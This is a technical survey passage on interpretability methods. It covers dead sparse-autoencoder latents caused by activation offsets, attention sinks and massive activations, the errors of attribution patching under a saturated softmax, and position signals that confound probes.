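The number of dimensions cancels out. How the mean is spread over the coordinates doesn't matter either, since ten dimensions with a mean of 316 each have the same effect as one with a mean of 1,000. So a training method that only spread a constant offset over many coordinates would remove the outlier dimensions without saving any latents.

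Many SAEs are of a type called TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest positive pre-activations out of $n$. In these, a latent must reach the top $k$ on at least one token. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts differ so much that nearly the same $k$ latents come out on top every time. The threshold is then about $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1-k/n)$ standard deviations above the average shift, and the same reasoning gives

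$$P(\text{dead by TopK}) \approx \Phi\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

With $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, $t_k$ is 2.42. At $\gamma = 5$, the two arguments are $-4.26/5 = -0.85$ and $2.42 - 0.85 = 1.57$, so about 20% of latents are dead by the first formula and 94% by the second. The 94% includes the 20%, because a latent that never exceeds zero can't reach the higher threshold.

| Offset severity γ | Dead by ReLU | Dead by TopK |
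|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| 30 | 44% | 99% |
| Limit for very large γ | 50% | 99.2% |

The testbeds described earlier would not reveal this problem. The Tracr example has $\gamma = 1$, for which the ReLU formula predicts one dead latent in 100,000, and SynthSAEBench-16k's deliberate bias is tiny compared with its activations.

### Tests on synthetic and real activations

Simon and colleagues first tested the formulas on toy data with 100 features in 50 dimensions and five features active in each sample. They varied a constant added to one dimension so that $\gamma$ ranged from about 1 to 50. The share of dead latents rose steadily with $\gamma$ and closely followed the ReLU formula. The TopK formula became accurate above $\gamma = 3$. Changing the spread of the data instead of its mean gave the same curves, which confirms that the share of dead latents depends on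 the ratio $\gamma$.

They then measured $\gamma$ and the share of dead latents in 454 layers of 19 models for language, images, proteins and DNA. The rank correlation between the two was 0.82 for latents dead by ReLU and 0.89 for those dead by TopK. This is strong support for formulas with no fitted parameters, although only 87 of the 454 layers came from language models.

The formulas are less accurate when the signal has heavier tails than a normal distribution. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, the largest signal among 100,000 samples was typically 8 standard deviations, compared with 4.3 for a normal distribution. As a result, some latents stayed alive that should have been dead according to the ReLU formula.

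A few very long activation vectors make $\gamma$ look too small because they increase the standard deviations more than the mean. Simon and colleagues therefore apply LayerNorm to each token before computing $\gamma$, though they train the SAEs on the original activations. Without this step, layers with a higher $\gamma$ in the image model DINOv3-7B appeared to have fewer dead latents.

### Slow recovery through the bias

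An SAE subtracts a bias from every activation, so training could in principle remove the offset by moving the bias to the mean, but in practice this can take too long. Simon and colleagues found that at $\gamma = 5$ or below, the bias covered about 99% of the distance to the mean within 200,000 training steps. At $\gamma = 20$ it had covered about 90% after two million steps, and at 30 or more only 50% to 70%. With such large offsets, 75% to 90% of latents were still dead at the end of training.

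The bias moves slowly for two reasons. First, the gradient for an encoder weight is multiplied by the activation, so it grows with the offset, but the bias gradient does not. Active latents therefore learn to reproduce the mean long before the bias does. Second, once they do, little reconstruction error remains to move the bias further. In one test at $\gamma = 20$, the bias reached 99% of the mean within 120,000 steps when Simon and colleagues froze all the other weights, but only 87% after a million steps of normal training.

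Latents that have positive pre-activations but fall short of the top $k$ recover much faster. As the always-active latents shrink, the threshold drops, and in the experiment at $\gamma = 20$ most of these latents exceeded it within about 200,000 steps. The same process pushes some active latents below zero, where only the bias can revive them. An auxiliary loss designed to revive dead latents prevented many of these new deaths at moderate values of $\gamma$. It could not help latents that started below zero, because its ReLU gives them no gradient.

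The absolute size of the offset also matters for recovery. AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, has about the same $\gamma$ as one layer of ESM3, roughly 15. About 98% of latents started dead for both, but AlphaFold3's mean vector is about 160 times longer. After the same amount of training, 98% of the AlphaFold3 latents were still dead, compared with 83% for the ESM3 layer.

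### Centring the activations

Mean-centring, which starts the SAE's bias at the mean activation, removes the shift from every latent and adds no computation when the SAE runs. In experiments by Simon and colleagues, it reduced the share of latents dead at initialization from 98% to under 5% for AlphaFold3 and from 83% to almost zero for ESM3.

The rescued latents were also useful. Simon and colleagues checked how many of 187 known biological concepts had a matching latent in SAEs trained on ESM3. A centred SAE with 2,048 latents matched 100 concepts, while an uncentred one with 8,192 latents matched 73. On toy data with $\gamma = 40$, the average cosine similarity between each true feature and its closest latent was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without.

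The mean can be a bad centre if a few tokens have extremely long vectors. At one layer of ModernBERT, 55% of latents started dead without centring, 89% after subtracting the mean, and none after subtracting the geometric median. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations. Because it uses distances instead of squared distances, a few extreme vectors hardly move it.

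Centring was more a convenience than a necessity for the language models in this study. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead latents on all of them, even where many latents had started dead. The models were GPT-2, Pythia and ModernBERT, all with well under a billion parameters, so the experiments don't show how severe the offset is in larger language models. Computing $\gamma$ from a sample of activations would measure it with much less compute than training an SAE.

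### Low-rank activations and whitening

Latents can also start dead if nearly all the variance in the activations lies in a few directions. A latent's signal is large only if its encoder direction overlaps with a direction in which the activations vary, so the latents that happen to overlap with those few directions fill the top $k$ places on every token.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, found a milder version of this in language models. They measured the effective rank, which describes how many directions the activations use in practice. If $p_k$ is the share of the $k$-th singular value in the sum of all singular values, the effective rank is

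$$\exp\left(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\right)$$

Effective rank equals the number of dimensions if all singular values are the same and approaches 1 if a single one dominates. Attention outputs had an effective rank of about 60% of the number of dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, 39% of the attention output's dimensions were enough to recover 99% of the performance lost by removing that output. The MLP output and residual stream needed more than 95% of their dimensions. Wang and colleagues trace much of the difference to the matrix that maps the heads' outputs back to the residual stream.

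In a public collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, activations with a lower effective rank had more dead latents. This is only a correlation, so Wang and colleagues also tested a remedy, Active Subspace Initialization. It projects the SAE's random starting directions onto the directions in which the activations vary most, without changing the activations. When they combined it with a version of Adam that updates its running averages only for latents with a gradient, the share of dead latents in a million-latent SAE trained on attention outputs fell from 87% to below 1%.

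Simon and colleagues found a much more extreme case in Evo1, a model of DNA, where four of 4,096 directions account for 99% of the variance. Centring reduced the share of latents dead at initialization from 96% to 73%. Standardizing each dimension reduced it only to 49%, because standardizing leaves the correlations between dimensions in place. PCA whitening removes those correlations by rotating the activations onto their principal components and dividing each component by its standard deviation, and it left no latents dead at initialization.

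Simon and colleagues suggest whitening when the effective rank is below about 2% of the number of dimensions. This threshold is not comparable with the 60% for attention outputs, because they compute each direction's share from its variance, which is proportional to the square of its singular value. Squaring exaggerates the differences between directions, so the same activations have a lower effective rank.

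Whitening changes what the SAE learns by making it reconstruct minor variations as accurately as major ones. A direction that originally had a thousandth of another's variance now counts equally in the squared error. Partial whitening is a possible compromise. In Evo1, raising each variance to the power 0.4 eliminated the dead latents and still gave higher-variance directions more weight. Active Subspace Initialization leaves the loss unchanged, but in Evo1 it worked only when it confined all the latents to one or two directions, which defeats the purpose of a large dictionary.

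## Attention sinks

Tokens with massive activations also attract attention. In most language models, many heads give a large share of their attention to the first token, whatever it is, and in some models also to the first full stop or line break. Researchers call these tokens attention sinks. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that sinks appear even in sequences of random tokens, so the meaning of the text can't explain them.

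The usual measure is the sink rate, the share of heads whose attention weight on the first token, averaged over all positions in the text, is at least 30%. A head that spread its attention evenly over the available tokens would average only 1.3% in a 512-token text. In LLaMA3 8B, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured sink rates of 85% to 100%.

### Why a head needs a sink

Suppose a head attends to earlier occurrences of the current word, and there are none. Because softmax weights sum to one, the head still outputs a weighted average of the earlier tokens' value vectors, even though none of those tokens is relevant.

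A sink avoids this. If 1,000 tokens have the same score and the sink's score is 11.5 higher, the sink receives 99% of the weight. If its value vector is also close to zero, the head writes almost nothing. The BOS token in Tracr works the same way, except that the compiler sets the score gap, whereas a language model has to learn it.

The sink's value vector doesn't have to be zero. Let $v_s$ be the sink's value and $A_{ij}$ the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. Because the weights sum to one, the head's average is

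$$\sum_j A_{ij}v_j = v_s + \sum_{j\neq s} A_{ij}(v_j - v_s)$$

So $v_s$ is the head's default output, and every other token moves the output away from it. If $v_s$ is the same in every text, it acts as a bias that later layers can adapt to.

### How normalization produces a fixed key

A sink can work in every text only if its key matches many different queries and depends little on the surrounding words. Sun and colleagues (2026) found that massive activations and normalization together produce such a key.

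In the LLaMA2-7B sentence from the section on massive activations, the vectors for the first token and the full stop differ more than threefold in length but are almost the same after normalization. Before normalization, the first token had activations of 2,622 and 1,547 in two dimensions where the full stop had 802 and 477. Ordinary dimensions had a spread of about 0.5. Dividing each vector by its root mean square, without applying the gain, changes the two large values to 55.1 and 32.5 for the first token and to 55.0 and 32.7 for the full stop. The values in all the other dimensions shrink to a few hundredths or less.

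The head then multiplies this vector by its key matrix. Only two of the vector's entries are large, so the key is approximately the same combination of two rows of that matrix for any text. Sun and colleagues found that sink keys typically occupy only one or two dimensions of a head's key space. A head can therefore learn queries that point towards this key and always give it a high score.

Not every head has a sink. According to Sun and colleagues, a head has one if its queries lie closer to the sink key than to ordinary keys. They illustrate the difference with two-dimensional t-SNE maps of one sink head and one ordinary head, but t-SNE doesn't preserve distances reliably. Their explanation of which heads develop sinks is therefore less well supported than their explanation of why the sink key is constant.

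Massive activations cause attention sinks in at least some trained models. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues stopped the massive activation from forming in LLaMA3 8B, the sink rate fell to zero in every layer.

### Why the first token

Li and colleagues (2026) attribute the first token's role as the sink to averaging. Because the first token attends only to itself, its attention output is a single value vector, whereas later tokens receive an average of several. If a head averages 25 independent vectors with equal weights, the result varies a fifth as much as a single vector. When they fed random tokens into LLaMA2-7B, the variation in the first layer's attention output dropped sharply after the first position. The first token's unusual vector then triggers the massive activation.

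They tested this in two ways. First, they blocked the token at index 10 from attending to anything before it, without changing how later tokens attended, and it became a new sink. Second, they left the attention pattern unchanged and enlarged the difference between that token's attention output and the average value vector. The larger the difference, the more attention the token received. Multiplying the whole output by the same factor did not create a sink, so increasing the vector's length is not enough.

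### Separating sinks from massive activations

Attention sinks and massive activations usually occur together, but a model can have one without the other. Sun and colleagues (2026) showed this by training 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-style models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, changing one part of the design at a time.

Two of the changes concern normalization. Sandwich normalization adds a second normalization layer after each block, which limits how much a block can add to the residual stream. DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a bounded function that acts on each dimension separately, so a huge value in one dimension can't shrink the others. Gated attention multiplies the attention output by factors that the model computes from the current token's vector, which can switch a head off directly. The last change is to the head dimension, the number of entries in a query or key.

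| Model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (32 heads of dimension 128) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Sandwich normalization | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich normalization, input normalized only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate for each channel | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Gate for each head | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
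| One gate for each token | 10.2 | 31.2% | 316 |
| Fixed gate for each head, independent of the input | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Head dimension 64 | 10.3 | 37.7% | 2,112 |
| Head dimension 32 | 10.5 | 27.9% | 829 |
| Head dimension 16 | 10.8 | 9.8% | 315 |
| Head dimension 8 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |

The changes to normalization cut the largest activation by 86% to 98%, but sinks remained common and perplexity did not worsen. Under DynamicTanh, the first token was still the sink, so the model must mark it in another way.

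The largest activation can also grow while attention sinks weaken. When Sun and colleagues computed the training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096, the largest activation rose to 38,470 and the sink ratio fell to 13%. Training longer, on twice the data, raised the sink ratio from 46% to 63% and halved the largest activation.

These results are consistent with the LLaMA3 experiment. LLaMA3's weights adapted to massive activations during training, so its sinks disappear when those activations are removed. A model trained without massive activations can develop sinks by other means.

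GPT-2 is an intermediate case, because fine-tuning removed normalization from a model that already had sinks. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that the length of the first token's vector in GPT-2 Medium normally grows from about 500 to 3,600 in an early layer, but stays between about 300 and 500 in the version without LayerNorm. The sink rate fell much less, from 55.3% to 45.3%. This is weaker evidence than Sun and colleagues' experiments, because a few hundred steps of fine-tuning may have left the original query and key weights largely intact.

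Head dimension has a large effect on the sink ratio. Sun and colleagues attribute this to small heads having too little room to separate the sink key from ordinary keys. But shrinking the heads while keeping 32 of them also reduces the total capacity of the attention block. When they kept the total constant, with 256 heads of dimension 16, the sink ratio was 30.8% instead of 9.8%, so much of the drop in the table comes from the loss of total capacity.

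The largest circuit model in InterpBench has a head dimension of 16, which might mean that it has few sinks. This is only an inference, because nobody has reported a sink rate for the model, and Sun and colleagues' results come from networks with billions of parameters trained on ordinary text.

### What sinks do

A common view is that a sink lets a head contribute almost nothing when it isn't needed. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues describe attention to BOS as an approximate "no-op" because the BOS value vector is close to zero. The gating experiments support this view, since sinks almost disappeared when each head or channel had a gate, apparently because the heads had another way to switch off.

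However, the gate had to respond to the context. Fixed gates and gates that depended only on word position left the sink ratio above 40%, and gates that depended only on the token's initial embedding left it at 31%. A sink head can thus be silent at one position and active at the next.

Another account is that sinks limit mixing between tokens. Every attention layer averages information across positions, and repeated averaging could make all the vectors alike. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues credit this account to Barbero and colleagues (2025) and suggest that models mix broadly in the early layers and then largely stop. In their experiments, the entropy of the attention weights was high in early layers and dropped sharply once massive activations appeared. But any head that puts most of its weight on one token has low entropy, so the drop would look the same whether sinks serve to limit mixing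 or the heads are simply idle.

Sun and colleagues found little sign that models trained on longer texts have more sinks. The sink ratio was 42% with a maximum context of 256 tokens and 46% with either 1,024 or 4,096. If limiting mixing were the main purpose of sinks, longer training texts would presumably require more of them.

They favour a third explanation, that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby words. In their models, sink heads attended mostly to the sink and to tokens close to the current one. Sinks also became rare when the training loss left out early positions, with a sink ratio of 1.2% when the loss covered only positions 2,048 to 4,096. The lay summary of the conference version, *Anatomy of Massive Activations and Attention Sinks* (2026), compares massive activations to hidden global settings and describes sinks as helping the model with local sentence structure.

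A sink can't by itself make a head prefer nearby tokens. It takes weight from near and distant tokens in the same proportion, so their relative shares stay the same. The preference has to come from the head's attention scores. The sink can only reduce the head's output when nothing nearby matches.

Sinks might also carry information through the amount of attention they receive, which varies. The sink's own vector can carry little, because it is nearly the same in every text. Tracr's counting operation uses the share of attention that goes to BOS to determine how many other tokens the program selected. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that the strength of middle-layer sinks in Pythia 410M changed with the prompt. A later layer could in principle read this strength from the size of the head's output, but the variation alone doesn't show that any layer does.

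The accounts overlap, and several could be true, each of different heads. All of them imply that a high weight on the first token usually doesn't mean the head is copying something from it, which is the most important point for interpretability.

### Attention weights and information flow

Attention sinks can badly mislead researchers, who often use a head's attention weights to judge where its information comes from. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.90 to a sink whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.08 to a name whose value vector has length 5. The sink contributes a vector of length 0.09 to the output and the name contributes one of length 0.40, so the sink has less than a quarter of the name's effect despite getting 11 times the attention.

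Value-weighted attention corrects this by measuring the length of what each token contributes:

$$\lVert A_{ij}\,v_j\,W_O\rVert$$

The matrix $W_O$ maps the head's average back to the residual stream. If we ignore $W_O$, the correction in the example lowers the sink's share of the two tokens' combined score from 92% to 18%. The correction adds little computation because the model has already calculated the weights and values.

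The correction helps less if the sink's value vector is long but constant, because the sink then gets a high score even though its contribution carries little or no information about the text. The formula given earlier lets a researcher treat $v_s$ as the head's default output and measure $A_{ij}\lVert (v_j-v_s)W_O\rVert$ instead. The sink's own score is then zero, and the other scores measure how far each token moves the head's output from that default.

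Both versions ignore direction, so two long contributions that cancel out both look important. For a question about a particular output, it is better to project each contribution onto the relevant direction and keep its sign. Neither version traces information back to its source. By the middle of the network, the vector at a name also contains information from earlier words.

### Gradients through a saturated softmax

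Sinks also cause trouble for attribution patching, which uses a gradient to estimate the effect of a change. If a token has attention weight $p$ and its score rises by $\Delta$ while the other scores stay the same, the new weight is

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\Delta}}{1-p+p\,e^{\Delta}}$$

The gradient of the weight $p$ with respect to the score is $p(1-p)$, so the linear estimate of the gain from raising the score by $\Delta$ is $\Delta\,p(1-p)$. If a key has a weight of 0.05 and its score rises by 5, its weight becomes 0.89, a gain of 0.84, but the linear estimate is only $5 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.24$. The softmax is saturated here, meaning its curve is nearly flat at the starting point and becomes steep only at higher scores.

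A strong sink makes such cases common, because it leaves every other token with a very small weight. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) gives the rule that a small weight $p$ becomes large only once its score has changed by about $\log(1/p)$, which is 3 for a weight of 0.05 and about 7 for 0.001. The gradient at the starting point does not reveal this threshold.

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified this as one of two main reasons why attribution patching misses important components. Their corrected method, AtP*, includes a fix for queries and keys. It recomputes the attention weights exactly, using the query or key from the other input, and applies the linear approximation only to the rest of the network:

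$$\sum_j (A'_{ij}-A_{ij})\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

Here $A'_{ij}$ are the recomputed weights and $m$ is the output measure. For a key, the method also sums over every position whose query can attend to it. In the example, the fix uses the true gain of 0.84 instead of 0.24.

Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. Kramár and colleagues tested it on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. On a prompt about cities and countries, many of the components that ordinary attribution patching wrongly ranked low were queries and keys whose replacement changed attention a lot. The fix corrected most of these errors.

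The other problem Kramár and colleagues identified is cancellation. A component can have a positive effect along one path and a negative effect along another, so a small error in either estimate can make the total look like zero. AtP* recomputes the gradient with one layer's contribution removed at a time and averages the sizes of the results. This takes an extra backward pass per layer, and they found it helped less when they averaged over many prompts.

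Later methods are designed to follow the curve rather than treat one nonlinear step exactly. The table compares them on the change in a single attention weight. In the second example, the weight starts at 0.001, as it might beside a strong sink, and the score rises by 8.

| Estimate of the gain | Weight 0.05, score +5 | Weight 0.001, score +8 |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Gradient plus second-order term | 0.77 | 0.04 |
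| Average of five gradients along the way | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| True value | 0.84 | 0.75 |

A second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient changes, corrects most of the error in the first example but almost none in the second. Averaging gradients works for both but requires more backward passes.

EAP-IG, a method for finding circuits, averages gradients in this way as it moves the input embeddings in steps from one prompt to the other (*Beyond Patching*, 2026). In the circuit benchmark that Edin and colleagues used, it scored 1.56 on average, while the single-gradient version scored 0.93. The improvement reflects every nonlinear part of the network, so saturated attention may account for only some of it. *EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) chooses the path adaptively to avoid flat regions and reports circuits up to 17.7% more faithful than those of existing methods.

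Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add second-order terms, either once or in several smaller steps. They measured the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of effects. On the indirect-object task, five steps reduced this error from 18.1% to 3.0% in GPT-2 and from 19.8% to 3.5% in Llama-3.1-8B. On factual questions in Gemma-2-2B, it fell only from 51.7% to 40.7%. In Pythia-410M, a single step raised the error from 22.3% to 47.5%, while five steps lowered it to 18.0%. The table above shows how a single step can go wrong when the change is too large.

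Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error arises in the network after the patched component, so a local correction can't remove it. Their experiments patched attention heads and, depending on the model, either MLP neurons before the activation function or whole MLP outputs. They didn't test the query-key fix, which applies to queries and keys that feed directly into a softmax. That fix doesn't address saturation in later heads, some of which their method can capture.

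Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, noticed that many attribution patching estimates for a given prompt are wrong in the same direction. They measured the true effects of a small sample of MLP neurons and shifted the remaining estimates by the sample's median error. In Gemma-2-9B, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to check the largest estimates. Corrections learned on earlier prompts were less dependable, cutting the error in average effects by 75% to 79% on factual questions but increasing it by 52% for one model on the indirect-object task.

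How much saturation matters depends on the intervention. *Whose Effect Is It?* found that freezing the attention weights preserved 90% of the effect of patching a whole activation, so most of that effect didn't depend on changes in attention. Patching a query or key has an effect only through the attention weights.

Testbeds can also exaggerate the problem. When a Tracr program selects nothing, an ordinary token's attention weight is about $e^{-50}$. Changing the token's key so that the program selects it raises its score by 100 and brings its weight to almost 1, but the gradient estimate of this increase in weight is only about $2\times10^{-20}$. Attribution patching would therefore miss this key, though it might find a similar one in a language model whose attention is less saturated.

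### When two tokens can replace each other

An attention score can look unimportant even when its effect is measured exactly. Edin and colleagues describe a head with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three tokens whose values are 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two scores sends all the attention to the other, so the output stays at 1 unless both are removed. They call this attention self-repair and found between 65 and 1,200 instances per input on average, depending on the model and dataset.

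In a model with two sinks, a researcher who blocks only one could wrongly conclude that a head doesn't depend on a sink. In LLaMA2-7B, for example, the first token and the first full stop have nearly identical normalized vectors, so they should also have nearly identical keys and values in each head. Blocking one would move most of its attention to the other and hardly change the output.

GIM, a method by Edin and colleagues, addresses self-repair by flattening the softmax when computing gradients, which approximates removing several attention scores at once. This step seems to matter less than the method's other changes. The comparisons measured how much the model's answer dropped after the highest-scoring input tokens were deleted, and leaving out the step changed that drop by 0.05 or less in 26 of 30 cases.

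The flattened gradient also measures something different from attribution patching. Zhang and Wang found that GIM estimated the effects of individual components significantly worse than ordinary attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. This is consistent with its high score for finding circuits, where many components change together.

### Removing the sink

Researchers sometimes block attention to a token to test whether a behaviour depends on it. When the token is a sink, blocking attention to it disturbs much more than that behaviour.

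Suppose a head gives 0.90 of its attention to the sink, 0.08 to a name and 0.02 to everything else. If a researcher blocks the name before the softmax, most of the freed weight goes to the sink, which rises to 0.98, and the weight on the rest of the text barely changes. If the researcher blocks the sink, the name's weight rises to 0.80 and the rest to 0.20. The head, which had been writing almost nothing, now writes a vector about ten times as long, as does every other head that uses the sink.

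The model may then fail at tasks that have nothing to do with the first token. This may partly explain why LLaMA2-7B breaks down when its massive activations are set to zero, since removing such activations eliminated the sinks in LLaMA3 8B. The evidence is indirect, because zeroing these values also changes the default output of each head.

Some experiments accidentally move or create a sink. Deleting BOS from the input puts an ordinary word in first position, where it will usually develop massive activations and become the new sink. Normalization then shrinks the part of the word's vector that carries its meaning. Blocking a token's attention to everything before it can also create a sink (Li et al., 2026), so a researcher who does this to stop information from reaching the token may change how all later tokens attend.

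The simplest precaution is to leave the first token in place and keep its keys and values from the original run. If the experiment has to change the sink, replacing its vector with an average is much safer than zeroing it. Measuring the loss on unrelated text also shows whether the intervention caused general damage.

### Models with a built-in off switch

Not all current models need a token as a resting place. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released with open weights in 2025, give each head a learned number $b$ in the softmax denominator:

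$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b}+\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the score of position $j$. The weights can now sum to less than one, so a head can switch off without attending to any token. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, also from 2025, uses gated attention. Ordinary softmax attention was still the design of the Llama 3 and Qwen3 models in which Sun and colleagues found sinks.

A learned term makes attention maps easier to read, because unused attention no longer appears on the first token. But it doesn't solve the gradient problem. The gradient of a weight with respect to its own score is still $A_{ij}(1-A_{ij})$, so a large $b$ shrinks it just as a strong sink would.

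Gated attention creates a new way to misread attention weights. A head can attend strongly to a relevant word while its gate is almost closed, so it adds very little to the residual stream. The attention map then looks meaningful and has no visible sink. For these models, value-weighted attention has to multiply each token's contribution by the gate's value before measuring the length of that contribution.

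## Position signals inside activations

An attention sink gives special status to one position, usually the first, but a trained model's activations also carry traces of every other position. These traces can mislead researchers even when their question has nothing to do with word order.

### How position enters a model

An attention score by itself depends on the contents of two vectors, not their positions in the text, so a model needs another source of information about word order. GPT-2 learns one vector for each position and adds it to the token's embedding before the first layer. Position information therefore shares 768 dimensions with everything else the model represents.

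Most newer models, including LLaMA, Qwen and Pythia, use rotary encoding, which acts only inside the attention heads. It takes pairs of entries in each query and key and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. If a pair turns by 0.1 radians per position, a query at position 12 turns by 1.2 and a key at position 9 by 0.9. Their dot product depends only on the difference of 0.3, and so on the distance of three tokens between them. Apart from the usual division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, the score is

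$$q_i^{\top} R(i-j)\, k_j$$

where $R(i-j)$ is the rotation for that distance. As Wang (2026) points out in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, such a model has no matrix of position vectors that a researcher could read from the weights.

The causal mask, which hides later tokens, gives a transformer information about position even without positional encodings. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly, so that its output at position $t$ is the average of the first $t$ value vectors. If those vectors are independent and equally long, the outputs at positions $s$ and $t$, with $s<t$, have a cosine similarity of about $\sqrt{s/t}$. This is 0.995 for positions 100 and 101 but only 0.10 for positions 1 and 101. Neighbouring positions therefore have similar vectors whatever the text is about, and normalization can't remove this similarity because it depends on the vectors' directions.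 *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) reports that in almost all layers of transformers without these encodings, trained or untrained, a probe predicted position best from these similarities.

In a Tracr model, position has its own labelled coordinates, so a researcher can check whether a probe puts any weight on them. Some programs mix position with content. Lindner and colleagues' program for sorting lists with duplicates adds a small multiple of the position to each number to break ties. The running fraction of "x" tokens also contains some information about position, since a value of 1/3 can occur only at multiples of 3. In a trained model, position can mix with content in any layer, and the activation directions have no labels.

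### Separating position from context

Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, find the position signal by averaging. They take several thousand texts of equal length and write the residual vector of text $c$ at position $t$ as

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}$$

The global mean $\mu$ is the average activation over all texts and positions. The position part $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average over texts at position $t$, minus $\mu$. The context part $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average over positions in text $c$, minus $\mu$. The last term is the remainder, which includes most information about the individual token.

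In GPT-2, the position parts form a smooth spiral that occupies about 11 of the 768 dimensions. The table gives averages over layers on OpenWebText. Relative size is the largest singular value of the position parts divided by that of the centred activations. The last column is the average cosine similarity between position and context parts, which would be about 0.1 for random directions.

| Model | Position encoding | Dimensions used | Relative size | Overlap with context |
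|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | learned vectors | 11.4 | 0.84 | 0.05 |
| BERT | learned vectors | 12.5 | 0.78 | 0.05 |
| BLOOM | distance penalty on attention scores | 10.2 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Llama 2 | rotary | 9.4 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

Position is a much smaller part of the activations in Llama 2, but it is less cleanly separated from context. On WikiText the overlap between them rises to 0.32, which weakens Song and Zhong's general claim that position and context are nearly at right angles. The size comparison is rough because it relies on largest singular values, which a few very long vectors can dominate.

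Song and Zhong also use the decomposition to split attention scores into terms for position and content. When a GPT-2 head attended to neighbouring tokens, the score came mostly from the match between the two tokens' position parts. When it attended to an earlier copy of the current token, the score came mostly from content.

The smooth spiral seems to depend on training with natural text or code. When Song and Zhong trained a four-layer transformer on addition, its position signal jumped abruptly between positions. The ten lowest frequencies accounted for only about half of the pattern of similarities between positions, compared with over 99% in GPT-2. InterpBench's networks also learned algorithmic tasks, so their position signals may have a different shape from a language model's.

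Some individual neurons track position too. Voita and colleagues (2023) described neurons in the OPT models that respond to a range of positions almost regardless of the text, more plainly in small models than in large ones. Gurnee and colleagues (2024) found position neurons among those that recur in GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. Both families use learned position vectors, so these studies provide little evidence about rotary models. But *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) shows that SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, a rotary model, have latents that track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text.

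### Measurements on rotary models

Rotary encoding alone leaves only a weak trace of absolute position in a model's activations, though a language model's causal mask can add to it. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) trained probes on encoders, which have no causal mask, so each token can attend to the whole text. The probes explained 99% of the variance in position in the first two layers with learned position vectors, but at most 32% in any layer with rotary encoding.

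The position signal can grow with depth. *Short Data, Long Context* (2026) fed a model the same content 64 times in one input and compared the repetitions. Their embeddings were identical, but rotary encoding introduced differences between them that grew from layer to layer.

*Through the Bottleneck* (2026) studied an attention design that compresses each token into a short vector before computing keys and values. A probe that sorted these compressed vectors into 16 position ranges was right 13% to 22% of the time. Chance is 6.25%, so some position information survived the compression, although the paper describes the result as near chance.

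A probe may also pick up how far a token is through a text, as a fraction of the text's full length. In *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models* (2025), the best probe on Qwen3-4B assigned tokens to the correct tenth of a reasoning trace 35.9% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. On a different kind of problem, its accuracy was 21.2%.

### When a probe reads position instead

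If a label correlates with position, a probe can score well without detecting the property of interest. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell grammatical subjects from objects in 1,000 sentences with one of each, where 900 of the subjects but only 200 of the objects are among the first five tokens. A rule that labels every early token a subject and every later one an object is right in 900 + 800 of 2,000 cases, or 85%. A probe with 88% accuracy beats this rule by only three points, so its accuracy alone is not good evidence that the model represents grammatical role.

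If a probe's direction is the difference between class averages, it directly includes any difference in position between the classes. Let $e$ and $l$ be the average position parts of early and late tokens. The subject average contains $0.9e + 0.1l$ and the object average contains $0.2e + 0.8l$, so the probe's direction contains $0.7(e-l)$. Steering the model along this direction would also shift its position signal.

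The simplest control is to report the position-only score, here 85%, next to the probe's score. This takes almost no extra work, but it doesn't show whether the probe relies on position.

The researcher could detect it by testing the probe on position-matched data: 200 subjects and 200 objects from early positions, and 100 of each from late positions. The early/late rule scores exactly 50% on this set. The test uses only 600 of the 2,000 tokens. Matching exact positions would discard even more, and the remaining sentences would be less typical.

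Subtracting the average vector at each position keeps all the data but can remove part of the signal. In the example, 82% of early tokens are subjects and 11% of late ones are, so the averages contain information about grammatical role. The subtraction leaves the gap between subjects and objects unchanged at any one position, but the gap averaged over the whole dataset shrinks to about half its original size. Estimating the position averages on unrelated text or random tokens avoids this, provided that position has a similar effect there.

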